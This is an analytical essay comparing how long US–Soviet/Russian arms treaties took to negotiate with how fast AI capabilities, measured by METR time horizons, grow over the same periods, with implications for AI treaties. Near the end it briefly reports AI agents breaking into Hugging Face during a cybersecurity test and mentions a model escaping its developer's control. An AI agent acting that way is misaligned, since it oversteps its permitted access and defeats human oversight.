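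The treaty may already have been failing before the invasion. Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks, recalled in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that it had about 55 of the 67 votes it needed if every senator voted. By his count, Carter would have had to win over about a dozen senators in an election year even without the invasion. Rowny opposed the treaty, so his count is not neutral. Southerland reported at the time in *Delay on SALT* that the White House had still been planning for a floor debate early in 1980 and a vote in the spring. According to a January 1980 press report in the CIA's files, Washington was divided over whether the treaty had been moribund before the invasion.

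### Seven years of informal observance

Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Reagan had called the treaty "fatally flawed" during his campaign, but as president he promised in May 1982 not to undercut it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. These pledges made the treaty politically binding. The two sides observed it for 89 months, from its signature until the American breach in November 1986. That was longer than they had spent negotiating it, and the breach came almost a year after the treaty would have expired.

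The sub-limits on MIRV launchers held. When the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union had 608 of these launchers on land and 144 on submarines. By 1986 it had built up to within a few launchers of both the 820 and 1,200 limits, according to Reagan's statement of 27 May (Reagan Library, 1986). In 1985 the United States dismantled the missile submarine *Sam Rayburn* as a new one entered service.

The Soviet Union did not make the reductions. The treaty required each side to cut to 2,250 launchers and bombers by the end of 1981, and the Soviet Union had 2,504 when it signed. In 1990 its defence ministry still reported 2,484, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. The number of Soviet missile warheads increased. In his May statement, Reagan said it had risen from about 7,000 in 1979 to more than 9,000, but in a letter to Congress that August he gave the starting figure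 as about 5,000.

It is hard to know how much more either side would have built without the limits. Reagan (1986) judged in his August *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting a Report* that the Soviet Union would not necessarily expand its forces much beyond its existing plans, because they were large enough. But the Soviet MIRV force stopped growing just short of two separate limits, which would be an odd coincidence if the limits had no effect. The cap on warheads per missile probably mattered more, since the SS-18 could carry so many.

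Most of the compliance disputes concerned the treaty's wording on types and testing rather than the numbers of launchers. In January 1984 the United States accused the Soviet Union of encrypting test signals, of testing a second new type of land-based missile when the treaty allowed one, and of "probably" deploying the banned SS-16. The treaty permitted encryption except where it impeded verification, so each side had to judge what the other needed to see. The Soviet government said that the second missile, the SS-25, was a modernised version of the old SS-13. According to a press account by Gertz (1986), American intelligence estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was about 50% higher than the SS-13's, far above the 5% difference the treaty permitted. The Soviet government made its own charges, including that the United States was circumventing the treaty by placing cruise missiles and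 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Europe. Because the treaty was unratified, each side could accuse the other only of breaking a political commitment.

In the spring of 1986 Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, argued that Soviet violations demanded a response. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral William Crowe, saw no operational reason to exceed the treaty's limits, according to American Foreign Relations. On 27 May Reagan announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on those limits. The United States first exceeded them on 28 November, when the 131st B-52 equipped for cruise missiles landed at a base in Texas and took the American total past 1,320, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*. The Soviet government said it would keep to the limits for the time being. At the end of 1989 the United States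 was 61 over the 1,320 limit, and the Soviet Union was still below all three sub-limits.

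## START I and New START: nine years of talks, then one

START I took 109 months to negotiate and New START about 11. Both treaties limited the same kinds of long-range weapons, and both let inspectors visit the other side's bases, which neither SALT agreement did. New START's negotiators could start from START I's text, so comparing the two treaties helps test whether first treaties are slow because negotiators have to invent everything. The comparison is imperfect because relations between the two governments also changed.

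| | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Formal talks open | 29 June 1982 | May 2009 |
| Signature | 31 July 1991 | 8 April 2010 |
| US Senate approval | 1 October 1992 | 22 December 2010 |
| Entry into force | 5 December 1994 | 5 February 2011 |
| Months from talks to signature | 109 | 11 |
| Months from signature to entry into force | 40 | 10 |

### Where the nine years went

In late 1983, 17 months into the START I talks, the United States began deploying new medium-range missiles in Western Europe. The Soviet delegation left Geneva without agreeing on a date to return. Talks resumed in March 1985, just as Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader.

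| Period | Months | State of the talks |
|---|---|---|
| June 1982 to November 1983 | 17 | First rounds in Geneva |
| November 1983 to March 1985 | 16 | No talks |
| March 1985 to September 1989 | 54 | Talks, with a dispute over missile defence blocking a treaty |
| September 1989 to July 1991 | 22 | Finishing the text |

The dispute concerned Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for shooting down missiles in flight, partly with lasers and particle beams in space. Soviet leaders argued that a country with such a shield would be tempted to strike first. They offered to cut their offensive weapons only if both sides promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for a fixed period. They first asked for 15 to 20 years, then came down to 10 when Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik in October 1986. Reagan would accept 10 years only if both sides eliminated all their ballistic missiles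 by the end, which would have left the United States with its advantage in bombers. The Americans later dropped that condition and offered at most seven years.

Yuri Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation from April 1989, recalls in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021) that he suggested a way out in February 1986. The Soviet government could give up the legal promise and instead announce that it would withdraw from START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, took notes but did not react. Three and a half years later, at a meeting in Wyoming, Shevardnadze offered much the same thing to the American secretary of state, James Baker, and the two sides could go ahead. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, but Russia did not use its right to leave START. Nazarkin is describing his own idea, but the Office of the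 Historian also counts the Wyoming meeting among the key moments in the talks.

The governments had stopped making START depend on their argument over space and defence, but the argument never ended. A separate group went on meeting about it until 1991, with about 20 Americans facing three Soviet delegates, and Nazarkin found its discussions futile.

The negotiators made some progress between 1985 and 1989. At Reykjavik, a working group under Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and the American adviser Paul Nitze outlined the main parameters of a treaty. Neither side formally agreed to them, and each afterwards relied on its own notes, but they became the basis of START I. A joint statement in December 1987 added basic formulas for counting weapons. That same month, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the two countries eliminated 2,692 ground-launched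 missiles, according to Global Zero. The treaty also gave them their first experience of inspecting each other's missile sites.

Much was still unsettled when George H. W. Bush succeeded Reagan in January 1989. Bush spent about five months reviewing the American position before he let the talks resume. In June, seven years after the first meeting, he approved positions on the fundamental limits, missiles in storage, bombers and cruise missiles, mobile missiles, and procedures for counting and verification, which together covered most of a treaty.

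### Six hundred pages of rules

The first draft of START I, in 1982, was 59 pages long, and the finished treaty was more than 600. Linton Brooks, by then the chief American negotiator, gave these figures at the closing session, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991). Much of the added text concerned how to count weapons and check the count.

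Within START I's overall limit of 6,000 warheads, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists limits of 4,900 warheads on ballistic missiles, 1,540 on heavy land-based missiles and 1,100 on mobile land-based missiles. Inspectors could not look inside every missile, so the treaty assigned a number of warheads to each type:

counted warheads on missiles = (deployed missiles of a type × warheads assigned to that type), added up over all types

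The treaty allowed 154 heavy missiles. At ten warheads each, they came to exactly 1,540.

Under this rule a government could gain a lot by changing the number of warheads assigned to a missile. Late in the talks the Soviet side wanted to count its rail-mobile SS-24 as carrying five warheads instead of ten, while keeping the warheads it took off. A speaker in *Engineer Memoirs*, a US Army oral history, called this a ploy. If the Soviet Union put the warheads back, it would have twice as many on those missiles as the treaty counted. The speaker also said the Soviet side resisted sharing radio data from missile tests and using throw-weight to define a new type of missile. Bush had called the remaining problems technical, which the speaker thought misleading.

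Mobile missiles were harder to count than missiles in silos, because a satellite can easily miss a launcher that moves by road or rail. The treaty therefore provided for permanent monitoring of some missile production in each country, along with 12 kinds of inspection and more than 80 kinds of notification. It also banned encrypting test signals, which SALT II had only partly restricted. An official analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website describes a separate agreement under which each side would exhibit its missiles and bombers so that the other could confirm their declared characteristics.

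Some of the rules covered very small details. The delegations recorded that the English "metric ton" and the Russian "ton" both meant 1,000 kilograms. They listed the equipment that neither side could keep at a closed missile base, including vehicles for training drivers. Their procedures for destroying mobile missiles assumed that nobody could remove the solid propellant without wrecking the motor, so they agreed that if either side began making motors with removable propellant, it would tell the other. A joint commission would then decide whether the procedures had to change. The delegations could not agree on a currency for inspection costs, so they left that for later.

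While the delegations were writing definitions, they were also bargaining over relative strength. The Soviet Union relied mainly on land-based missiles, while the United States was stronger in bombers and submarines, so almost any counting rule helped one side more than the other. Nazarkin attributes many of the difficulties after 1989 to each side's wish to exploit these differences.

Outside pressure helped the two sides finish. In February 1990 Senators John Warner and Sam Nunn warned Bush that Congress would not keep funding several new strategic weapons without a breakthrough in arms control. In early 1991, after the Gulf War and with the Soviet economy in steep decline, Bush told his officials to hurry to finish the treaty before a summer summit in Moscow. The delegations negotiated the last details through the night of 28 July and initialled the text the next morning. In the rush,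 the Americans brought an outdated version of the joint statement on weapon storage areas and had to exchange the correct one later that day.

The last 22 months are a reasonable first estimate of how long the verification and counting rules took to negotiate, because by then both presidents wanted a treaty and had set aside the missile-defence dispute. Adding the work done before 1989 would raise the estimate, and removing the time spent bargaining over the limits themselves would lower it.

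### Forty months to enter into force

Bush and Gorbachev signed START I on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, leaving its strategic weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992 all four countries signed the Lisbon Protocol with the United States, taking on the Soviet Union's obligations under START I. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons.

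The US Senate approved START I in October 1992, but the treaty entered into force only 26 months later, on 5 December 1994, after Belarus, Kazakhstan and finally Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No technical problem in the text caused the delay. The parties then had 84 months to reach the final limits in three phases, according to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*. They finished in 2001, more than 19 years after the first meeting in Geneva.

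### New START in eleven months

START I was due to expire on 5 December 2009, which would end its inspections and data exchanges. Barack Obama and the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, wanted a replacement in place by then. Their delegations began formal talks in May 2009, and the two presidents signed New START in Prague the following April. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

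The New START negotiators could build on experience with START I. American and Russian inspectors had been visiting each other's missile, submarine and bomber bases for 15 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START*. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, testified in *The New START Treaty* that the two sides understood each other's forces far better than they had when they negotiated START I. Several members of both delegations had helped carry out that treaty, and the American team had especially many former inspectors. The negotiators took many of the new rules from START I and tried to make them simpler and less disruptive.

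The delegations still had to write some new inspection rules. START I assigned each missile type a number of warheads, but under New START inspectors could arrive at short notice and count the warheads on a particular missile. Liang and Kimball, in *New START on the Brink* (2026), call New START the first treaty to provide for such counts. The delegations also specified what inspectors could bring, including flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", as Dumbacher notes in *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026).

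The verification rules may have taken much less than 11 months. In a November 2009 speech, Senator Jon Kyl complained that the delegations had spent the first half of the year on a joint understanding about their goals and, according to press reports, were only then turning to verification (Kyl, 2009). If he was right, they wrote most of the inspection rules in under five months. Kyl was relying on newspapers and later voted against the treaty, so he may have exaggerated how late that work began. Even if it took a few months more, the delegations still worked far faster than START I's negotiators, who were fighting over verification rules nine years after they began.

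The deadline gave both governments a reason to hurry, because once it passed each would know less about the other's forces. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces, told Congress that without a treaty the United States would have neither limits on Russian forces nor insight into them. The negotiators still missed the deadline by four months.

### Fourteen months without inspections

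The last American inspector had to leave Russia by midnight on 4 December 2009. Nearly a year later, the United States had still received no data on Russian strategic forces and inspected no bases, according to Gottemoeller's *Let's Get Back to Work with Russia* (2010). A third agreement, the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (SORT) of 2002, remained in force and limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads, but it had no verification measures of its own and relied on those in START I.

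Kyl had foreseen the gap. He said he had spoken to members of both delegations in Geneva and found that they had hardly discussed what would happen between the old treaty's expiry and the new one's entry into force. He said this "borders on malpractice".

He then led the senators who prolonged the gap in inspections by delaying approval of the new treaty. They wanted a long-term plan and budget for modernising American nuclear weapons, and in November 2010 the administration raised its planned spending on the weapons complex to an average of $8.5 billion a year. After eight days of floor debate, the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, six more than the required two thirds. Russia's parliament completed its approval on 26 January 2011, and the treaty entered into force on 5 February, 14 months after the inspectors had left.

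### Inherited rules or an easy year?

One explanation for New START's speed is that negotiators had already settled the hardest issues in START I. Another is that both presidents in 2009 wanted a treaty and were willing to accept a modest one. The new warhead limit was about 30% below SORT's upper limit, but that figure overstates the reduction, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead although a B-52 could carry 20 cruise missiles. The treaty also left missile defence programmes largely unconstrained, whereas disputes over them had blocked START I for years. Other attempts at agreement help to separate the two explanations.

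| Attempt | Inspection rules to build on | Political conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I, last stage, 1989–1991 | Some, from the INF Treaty | Both presidents wanted a treaty | Signed after 22 months |
| START II, 1992–1993 | START I | Both presidents wanted a treaty | Signed within 7 months of an outline, never in force |
| START III, from 1997 | START I | Presidents agreed an outline, then talks broke down | Never signed |
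| New START, 2009–2010 | START I | Both presidents wanted a treaty | Signed after 11 months |
| Obama's proposal for a further one-third cut, 2013 | New START | Vladimir Putin rebuffed it | No treaty |
| US–Russian talks, 2020 | New START | Washington also wanted China to take part | No agreement |

START III and the attempts of 2013 and 2020 failed even though a working inspection system was already in place. Rules carried over from an earlier treaty don't produce a new one when one of the governments doesn't want it on the available terms.

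The other three rows suggest how much time the rules save when both presidents are willing. The last stage of START I took 22 months and its successors took 7 and 11, so inheriting the rules may have saved about a year. That is a large share of the drafting time but a small part of the 98-month difference between START I and New START, most of which came from the Soviet walkout and the years of argument over missile defence.

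A year may be too low an estimate, though three cases are too few to settle the figure. START I's delegations had already been drafting for several years by 1989, and Gottemoeller's team did not have to repeat that work in 2009 either. But START I was the first treaty to reduce strategic forces, so some of its extra months probably went on bargaining that New START's modest cuts did not require.

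Governments negotiating limits on AI would have no former inspectors or agreed counting rules, so the last stage of START I is a better comparison than New START. That stage took nearly two years with both presidents pushing for a result.

### How New START ended

New START was to last ten years, with one possible extension of five. Both sides met its limits by the February 2018 deadline. In 2020 the first Trump administration tried to bring China into the talks, then proposed a short extension if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia refused. Joe Biden took office on 20 January 2021, and he and Putin agreed to the full five years on 3 February, two days before the treaty would have lapsed. They could do this quickly because the treaty already allowed the extension.

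By then the inspections had stopped, because the two governments had paused them in 2020 during the pandemic and never restarted them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Putin said it would not resume unless the United States ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks. Russia halted its data exchanges and notifications, and the United States then did the same. Putin later said that Russia would still observe the main limits.

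Russia seems largely to have kept to New START's limits. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year, but it was confident that there had been no large-scale breach. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that this judgement came from satellites and other intelligence, without inspections. With these methods the Americans could rule out a large build-up but could not determine whether Russia was just under the limit or just over it.

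On 22 September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but his government sent no formal reply in the four and a half months before the deadline. In January he said "If it expires, it expires" and "We'll do a better agreement," according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and that day Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty.

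Thomas DiNanno, Trump's under secretary of state for arms control, objected that New START did not cover shorter-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, and that China's arsenal was growing fast. Some experts also saw no point in keeping numerical limits without inspections to check them. These objections did not require Trump to turn down a one-year arrangement. Pavel Podvig, who directs the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, told The Moscow Times that the United States could have kept the limits for another year while it sought a deal with China.

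For some days it was unclear whether the limits still applied. Axios reported that American and Russian officials in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing them informally for six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, confirmed the discussion (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026), but American officials did not. On 11 February Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Six days later Christopher Yeaw, an American assistant secretary of state, said of a temporary deal, "I know of no such agreement" (Arms Control Association, *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026). He added that the matter was still up to the president.

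Either side could exceed the old limits faster than the two could negotiate new ones. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Adding 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines would take many months, because each submarine has to return to port. Refilling 50 empty missile silos would probably take several years. Russia could add several hundred warheads to its existing missiles. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double, though the federation thinks that large a build-up is highly unlikely.

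### Successor talks

In late September 2026 Peskov said that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" and that he expected them to be long and meticulous (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). They would probably be long even if both governments wanted a treaty. The Americans want to cover Russia's shorter-range warheads and new kinds of delivery system, as well as China's forces. START I and New START offer few rules for counting warheads in storage, and China has never accepted inspections of this kind.

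The experience behind New START is also disappearing. Nobody has carried out an inspection under the treaty since 2020, and the US government has cut funding for several of the offices that would prepare a successor. Michael Elliott, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff in the 2009 talks, told Dumbacher that experienced people used to teach the next generation. "That train has been broken now," he said, though he thought it could be rebuilt.

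On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, the first summit of the three countries' leaders. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The statement also gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has long refused to negotiate until the other two make deep cuts. Xi's published remarks did not repeat that condition, which may be a sign that China's position is shifting.

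After the summit, Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States was still not negotiating with either Russia or China. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said the day after the summit that there were no grounds to speak of starting a formal dialogue, whether with the United States alone or with China as well, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

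## What AI models did in the same lengths of time

Suppose two governments signed an AI treaty in December 2026. If their talks had lasted as long as New START's, they would have begun around the end of 2025. The start date would have been June 2024 for talks as long as SALT I's, May 2020 for SALT II's and November 2017 for START I's. The governments would have begun negotiating with very different AI technology in mind.

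| Talks as long as | Opening date | Leading model or method | What it could do | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START I (109 months) | November 2017 | The transformer, a neural network design | Translate sentences | Not measured |
| SALT II (79 months) | May 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Write short texts and continue a pattern from a few examples | 9 seconds |
| SALT I (30 months) | June 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Write and correct short programs | 11 minutes |
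| New START (11 months) | Around the end of 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Do about half of the software tasks that take a person most of a working day | About 6 hours |
| For comparison | Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra | Match or beat skilled people on most coding tasks in METR's tests | Up to 27 hours for public models |

METR estimated the horizons using three sets of tasks, the latest harder than the others. The estimates are good enough to tell a horizon of seconds from one of hours, but not to calculate exactly how many times longer one is than the other.

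In November 2017, the transformer was five months old. Google researchers had designed it for translation. The most celebrated AI system of that autumn, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, could only play Go, and OpenAI did not release its first GPT model until June 2018. Diplomats who opened talks in November 2017 would have had to change the subject of their treaty at least twice, first when language models became useful and again when companies turned them into agents that use software tools.

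GPT-3, released at the end of May 2020, had a time horizon of 9 seconds. The horizon has since grown to 27 hours, an increase of roughly 10,000-fold, or about one doubling every six months. Since June 2024 it has grown about 150-fold. Even in 11 months, the time New START took to negotiate, it grew about fourfold.

### How often the laboratories release models

OpenAI took almost three years to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4, longer than the SALT I talks lasted. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts the flagship models released since then by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot. These laboratories released 8 in 2023, on average 38 days apart. They released 24 in 2025 and another 23 in the first half of 2026, when the average gap was 8 days.

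That gap is short partly because it combines the releases of seven companies. With 23 releases in six months, each company brought out a flagship about every eight weeks on average. OpenAI kept a similar pace, releasing GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026 and GPT-5.4 on 5 March. At the pace of early 2026, the seven companies would release about 40 flagships during talks as long as New START's.

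New flagship models come out every week or so, but clear advances take a few months, so many of these releases would not matter to a negotiator. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon scored 61 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, one point more than Gemini 4 Carbon. It was also about 17% cheaper per task, which customers will notice but which hardly changes what the best models can do. METR measured six leading models released between December 2025 and April 2026, and only three set a new record for time horizon.

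### How METR calculates the doubling time

To find the doubling time, METR takes the models that were the best at the time of their release and fits a straight line to their horizons on a logarithmic scale:

log₂ *h* = *a* + *t*/*d*

Here *h* is the horizon, *t* is the release date in months, *a* is the starting level and *d* is the doubling time. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the points lie on a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

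The estimated doubling time depends on which models are included. METR found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161 days) and 89 days for models released since 2024. A later starting date captures recent acceleration but leaves fewer models, so one unusually good or bad result can shift the estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimate of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days, which falls between the two.

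Uncertainty about individual horizons has grown as the models have improved. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the revised set that take people eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the others. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a 2026 note, METR reported that correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models.

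Human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to the strongest people. If it did, its times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, which could distort the doubling time as well as the horizons.

For the November update METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. The models did worse on the open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, but the 3.6-month figure applies mainly to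 software work that a computer can check.

The new tasks also make it risky to combine a horizon from one set of tasks with a doubling time from another. If Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February, doubling every 3.6 months would have taken the best models to about 75 hours by 20 November, but METR reported 27 hours. The February estimate may have been too high, and the newer tasks are harder, so the difference is not good evidence of a slowdown, and 75 hours is not a reliable estimate.

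### Converting months of talks into AI progress

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the formula for growth during a negotiation becomes:

factor = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

Twelve months contain 3.3 doublings, a factor of about 10, and thirty months contain 8.3, a factor of about 320. The factor is much larger when the count runs to entry into force instead of signature. New START took 11 months from the first talks to signature, a factor of about 8, and 21 months to entry into force, a factor of about 57.

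The choice of doubling time makes a moderate difference over a year and an enormous one over the length of SALT II.

| Doubling time | 12 months | 30 months | 79 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (2019 to 2025) | 3 | 20 | 2,500 |
| 4.3 months (since 2023, revised tasks) | 7 | 130 | 340,000 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 10 | 320 | 4 million |
| 2.9 months (since 2024, revised tasks) | 18 | 1,300 | 160 million |

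Multiplying 27 hours by 10 gives 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Multiplying it by 320 gives more than four working years. After 79 months, in July 2033, the formula gives about 109 million hours, or about 54,000 years of one person's work. METR could never time anyone on such a task. The trend can't be projected that far, so the figure is useless as a forecast of AI in 2033.

Cotra doubts that "time horizon" means much once tasks take several weeks. Several people cannot usefully share the work of fixing one small bug, because each step depends on the one before, but they can divide a month-long software project into pieces and work on them in parallel. If most very long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others doing it.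 Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since splitting up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead.

Cotra's forecasts show that the horizon is hard to predict even over much shorter periods. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess was that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, that looked far too low, and Cotra guessed more than 100 hours. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to the first guess, though the harder tasks again prevent a fair comparison. Cotra, a specialist with access to the data, changed a ten-month forecast by a factor of four in less than two months, so a treaty that relied on predicting the horizon even 30 months ahead would be very vulnerable to forecasting errors.

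### Whether treaties would come too late

The simplest conclusion from these figures is that an AI treaty would be out of date by the time governments signed it. If a draft from June 2024 had defined dangerous models as those with a horizon slightly above the best at the time, it would now cover many ordinary commercial products. Negotiators would have to exempt most of these products or try to restrain an industry that had already sold them to the public.

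Total negotiating times overstate the problem, because much of that time had little to do with the text. The horizon would grow by a factor of about 10 over the 12 months of drafting in SALT I, compared with 320 over the whole negotiation. It would grow by a factor of about 70 over the 22 months of START I's last stage, compared with an implausibly large factor over the whole negotiation. Even a factor of 10 would make a treaty obsolete if it named models or fixed a level of ability, so political will alone would not solve the problem.

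Some kinds of rule stay useful for longer. The ABM Treaty's ban on missile defences in space did not need a new number each time the technology improved. A ban on letting AI systems control nuclear launches could work similarly, since it would apply to weak and strong models alike. The mismatch between the pace of negotiation and the pace of AI progress is most damaging to agreements that cap AI capability, unless they enforce the cap through something that changes more slowly or can update it without renegotiating the treaty.

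The effects of a late agreement would also be harder to reverse for AI than for missiles. START I made both sides destroy weapons they had already built, and each could watch the other do it. A developer can copy a trained model's files in hours and cannot convincingly prove that it has deleted every copy.

Missile technology also moved fast, which is a fair reason to doubt that AI is a special case. The United States began deploying MIRVs during the SALT I talks, and the long-range cruise missile became central to its plans during the SALT II talks. The SALT II treaty eventually limited both weapons, so negotiators can sometimes deal with a technology that arrives during the talks, even if doing so takes years.

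The objection is only partly right. MIRVs roughly doubled the number of warheads on American land-based missiles, and the air force needed several years to fit them. In the 30 months since June 2024, the best time horizon has grown about 150-fold. That does not make AI 150 times as dangerous, and warhead counts and time horizons are too different to compare the two factors directly, so the number of generations is a more useful comparison. The SALT I delegations had to cope with one major change in what a missile could carry, while AI negotiators over the same length of time would have seen about seven doublings and might have had to reopen the text after several of them. Each side in SALT could also watch the other's flight tests, often long before the new missiles were ready, whereas a government may learn about a rival's new model only when a company announces it.

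### If AI speeds up AI research

The conversion formula assumes that the doubling time stays the same. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), argue that AI systems able to do research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. At ten times the usual pace, talks as long as SALT I's would span 25 years' worth of ordinary progress, and negotiation and ratification would not necessarily speed up.

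A small, steady acceleration has large effects. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for *n* doublings is then:

months = 36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

After 12 months the horizon has grown by a factor of about 14 instead of 10. After 30 months it has doubled 17 times, for a factor of about 130,000 instead of 320. The number of doublings grows without limit as the time approaches 36 months, which is impossible, so growth would have to slow before then. The 10% figure is only an illustration. METR found that growth at a constant rate fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than growth that speeds up in this way, but it has since measured faster rates, which make that finding less reassuring.

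An assessment of Anthropic that METR published in November 2026, based on unusual access to the company, provides some direct evidence that AI progress is accelerating. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment and concludes that time is running out. METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

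Progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores accelerated 1.9-fold, but METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Outsiders cannot settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Halving METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months because of this result would be a mistake. That figure already reflects models released after October 2025, so halving it would partly count the same acceleration twice.

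Evidence from everyday work suggests a slower process. Naam compared an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, at 80% success, with data from inside two AI companies. The ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial in which the research organisation Epoch AI gave six current models some of its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two that lead its index of capabilities. AI research also involves choosing which questions are worth asking, and METR's models did badly at something similar when they designed tests.

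These results are consistent with the finding about Anthropic. A company could double its pace by giving models the coding and experiments that a computer can check, while people still make most of the judgements. How much further the pace can rise depends on whether those judgements become the bottleneck. A government planning a year of talks would be prudent to allow for more than a tenfold increase in the horizon, but nobody has good grounds for choosing a particular number.

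### Whether society's slower pace leaves enough time

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a more hopeful view of institutions in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. On this view, time horizons are the wrong measure to compare with the length of treaty negotiations, because a model that can do a month's work changes little until people reorganise a workplace around it.

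This argument is convincing for effects that require many people to act. A hospital has to satisfy regulators and retrain its staff before AI changes how it treats patients, and an army has to buy equipment, write doctrine and run exercises. The poor results at Epoch AI also help explain why firms cannot simply replace employees with each new model. A treaty on how armies use AI could therefore have several years in which to work, even if laboratories released dozens of models in the meantime.

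The argument that slow adoption gives protection is much less convincing for harms that a single developer, user or AI system could cause. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test, and no business had to adopt the agents first. Slow adoption would give little protection against a model that could help a small group make a biological weapon, and none against one that escaped its developer's control.

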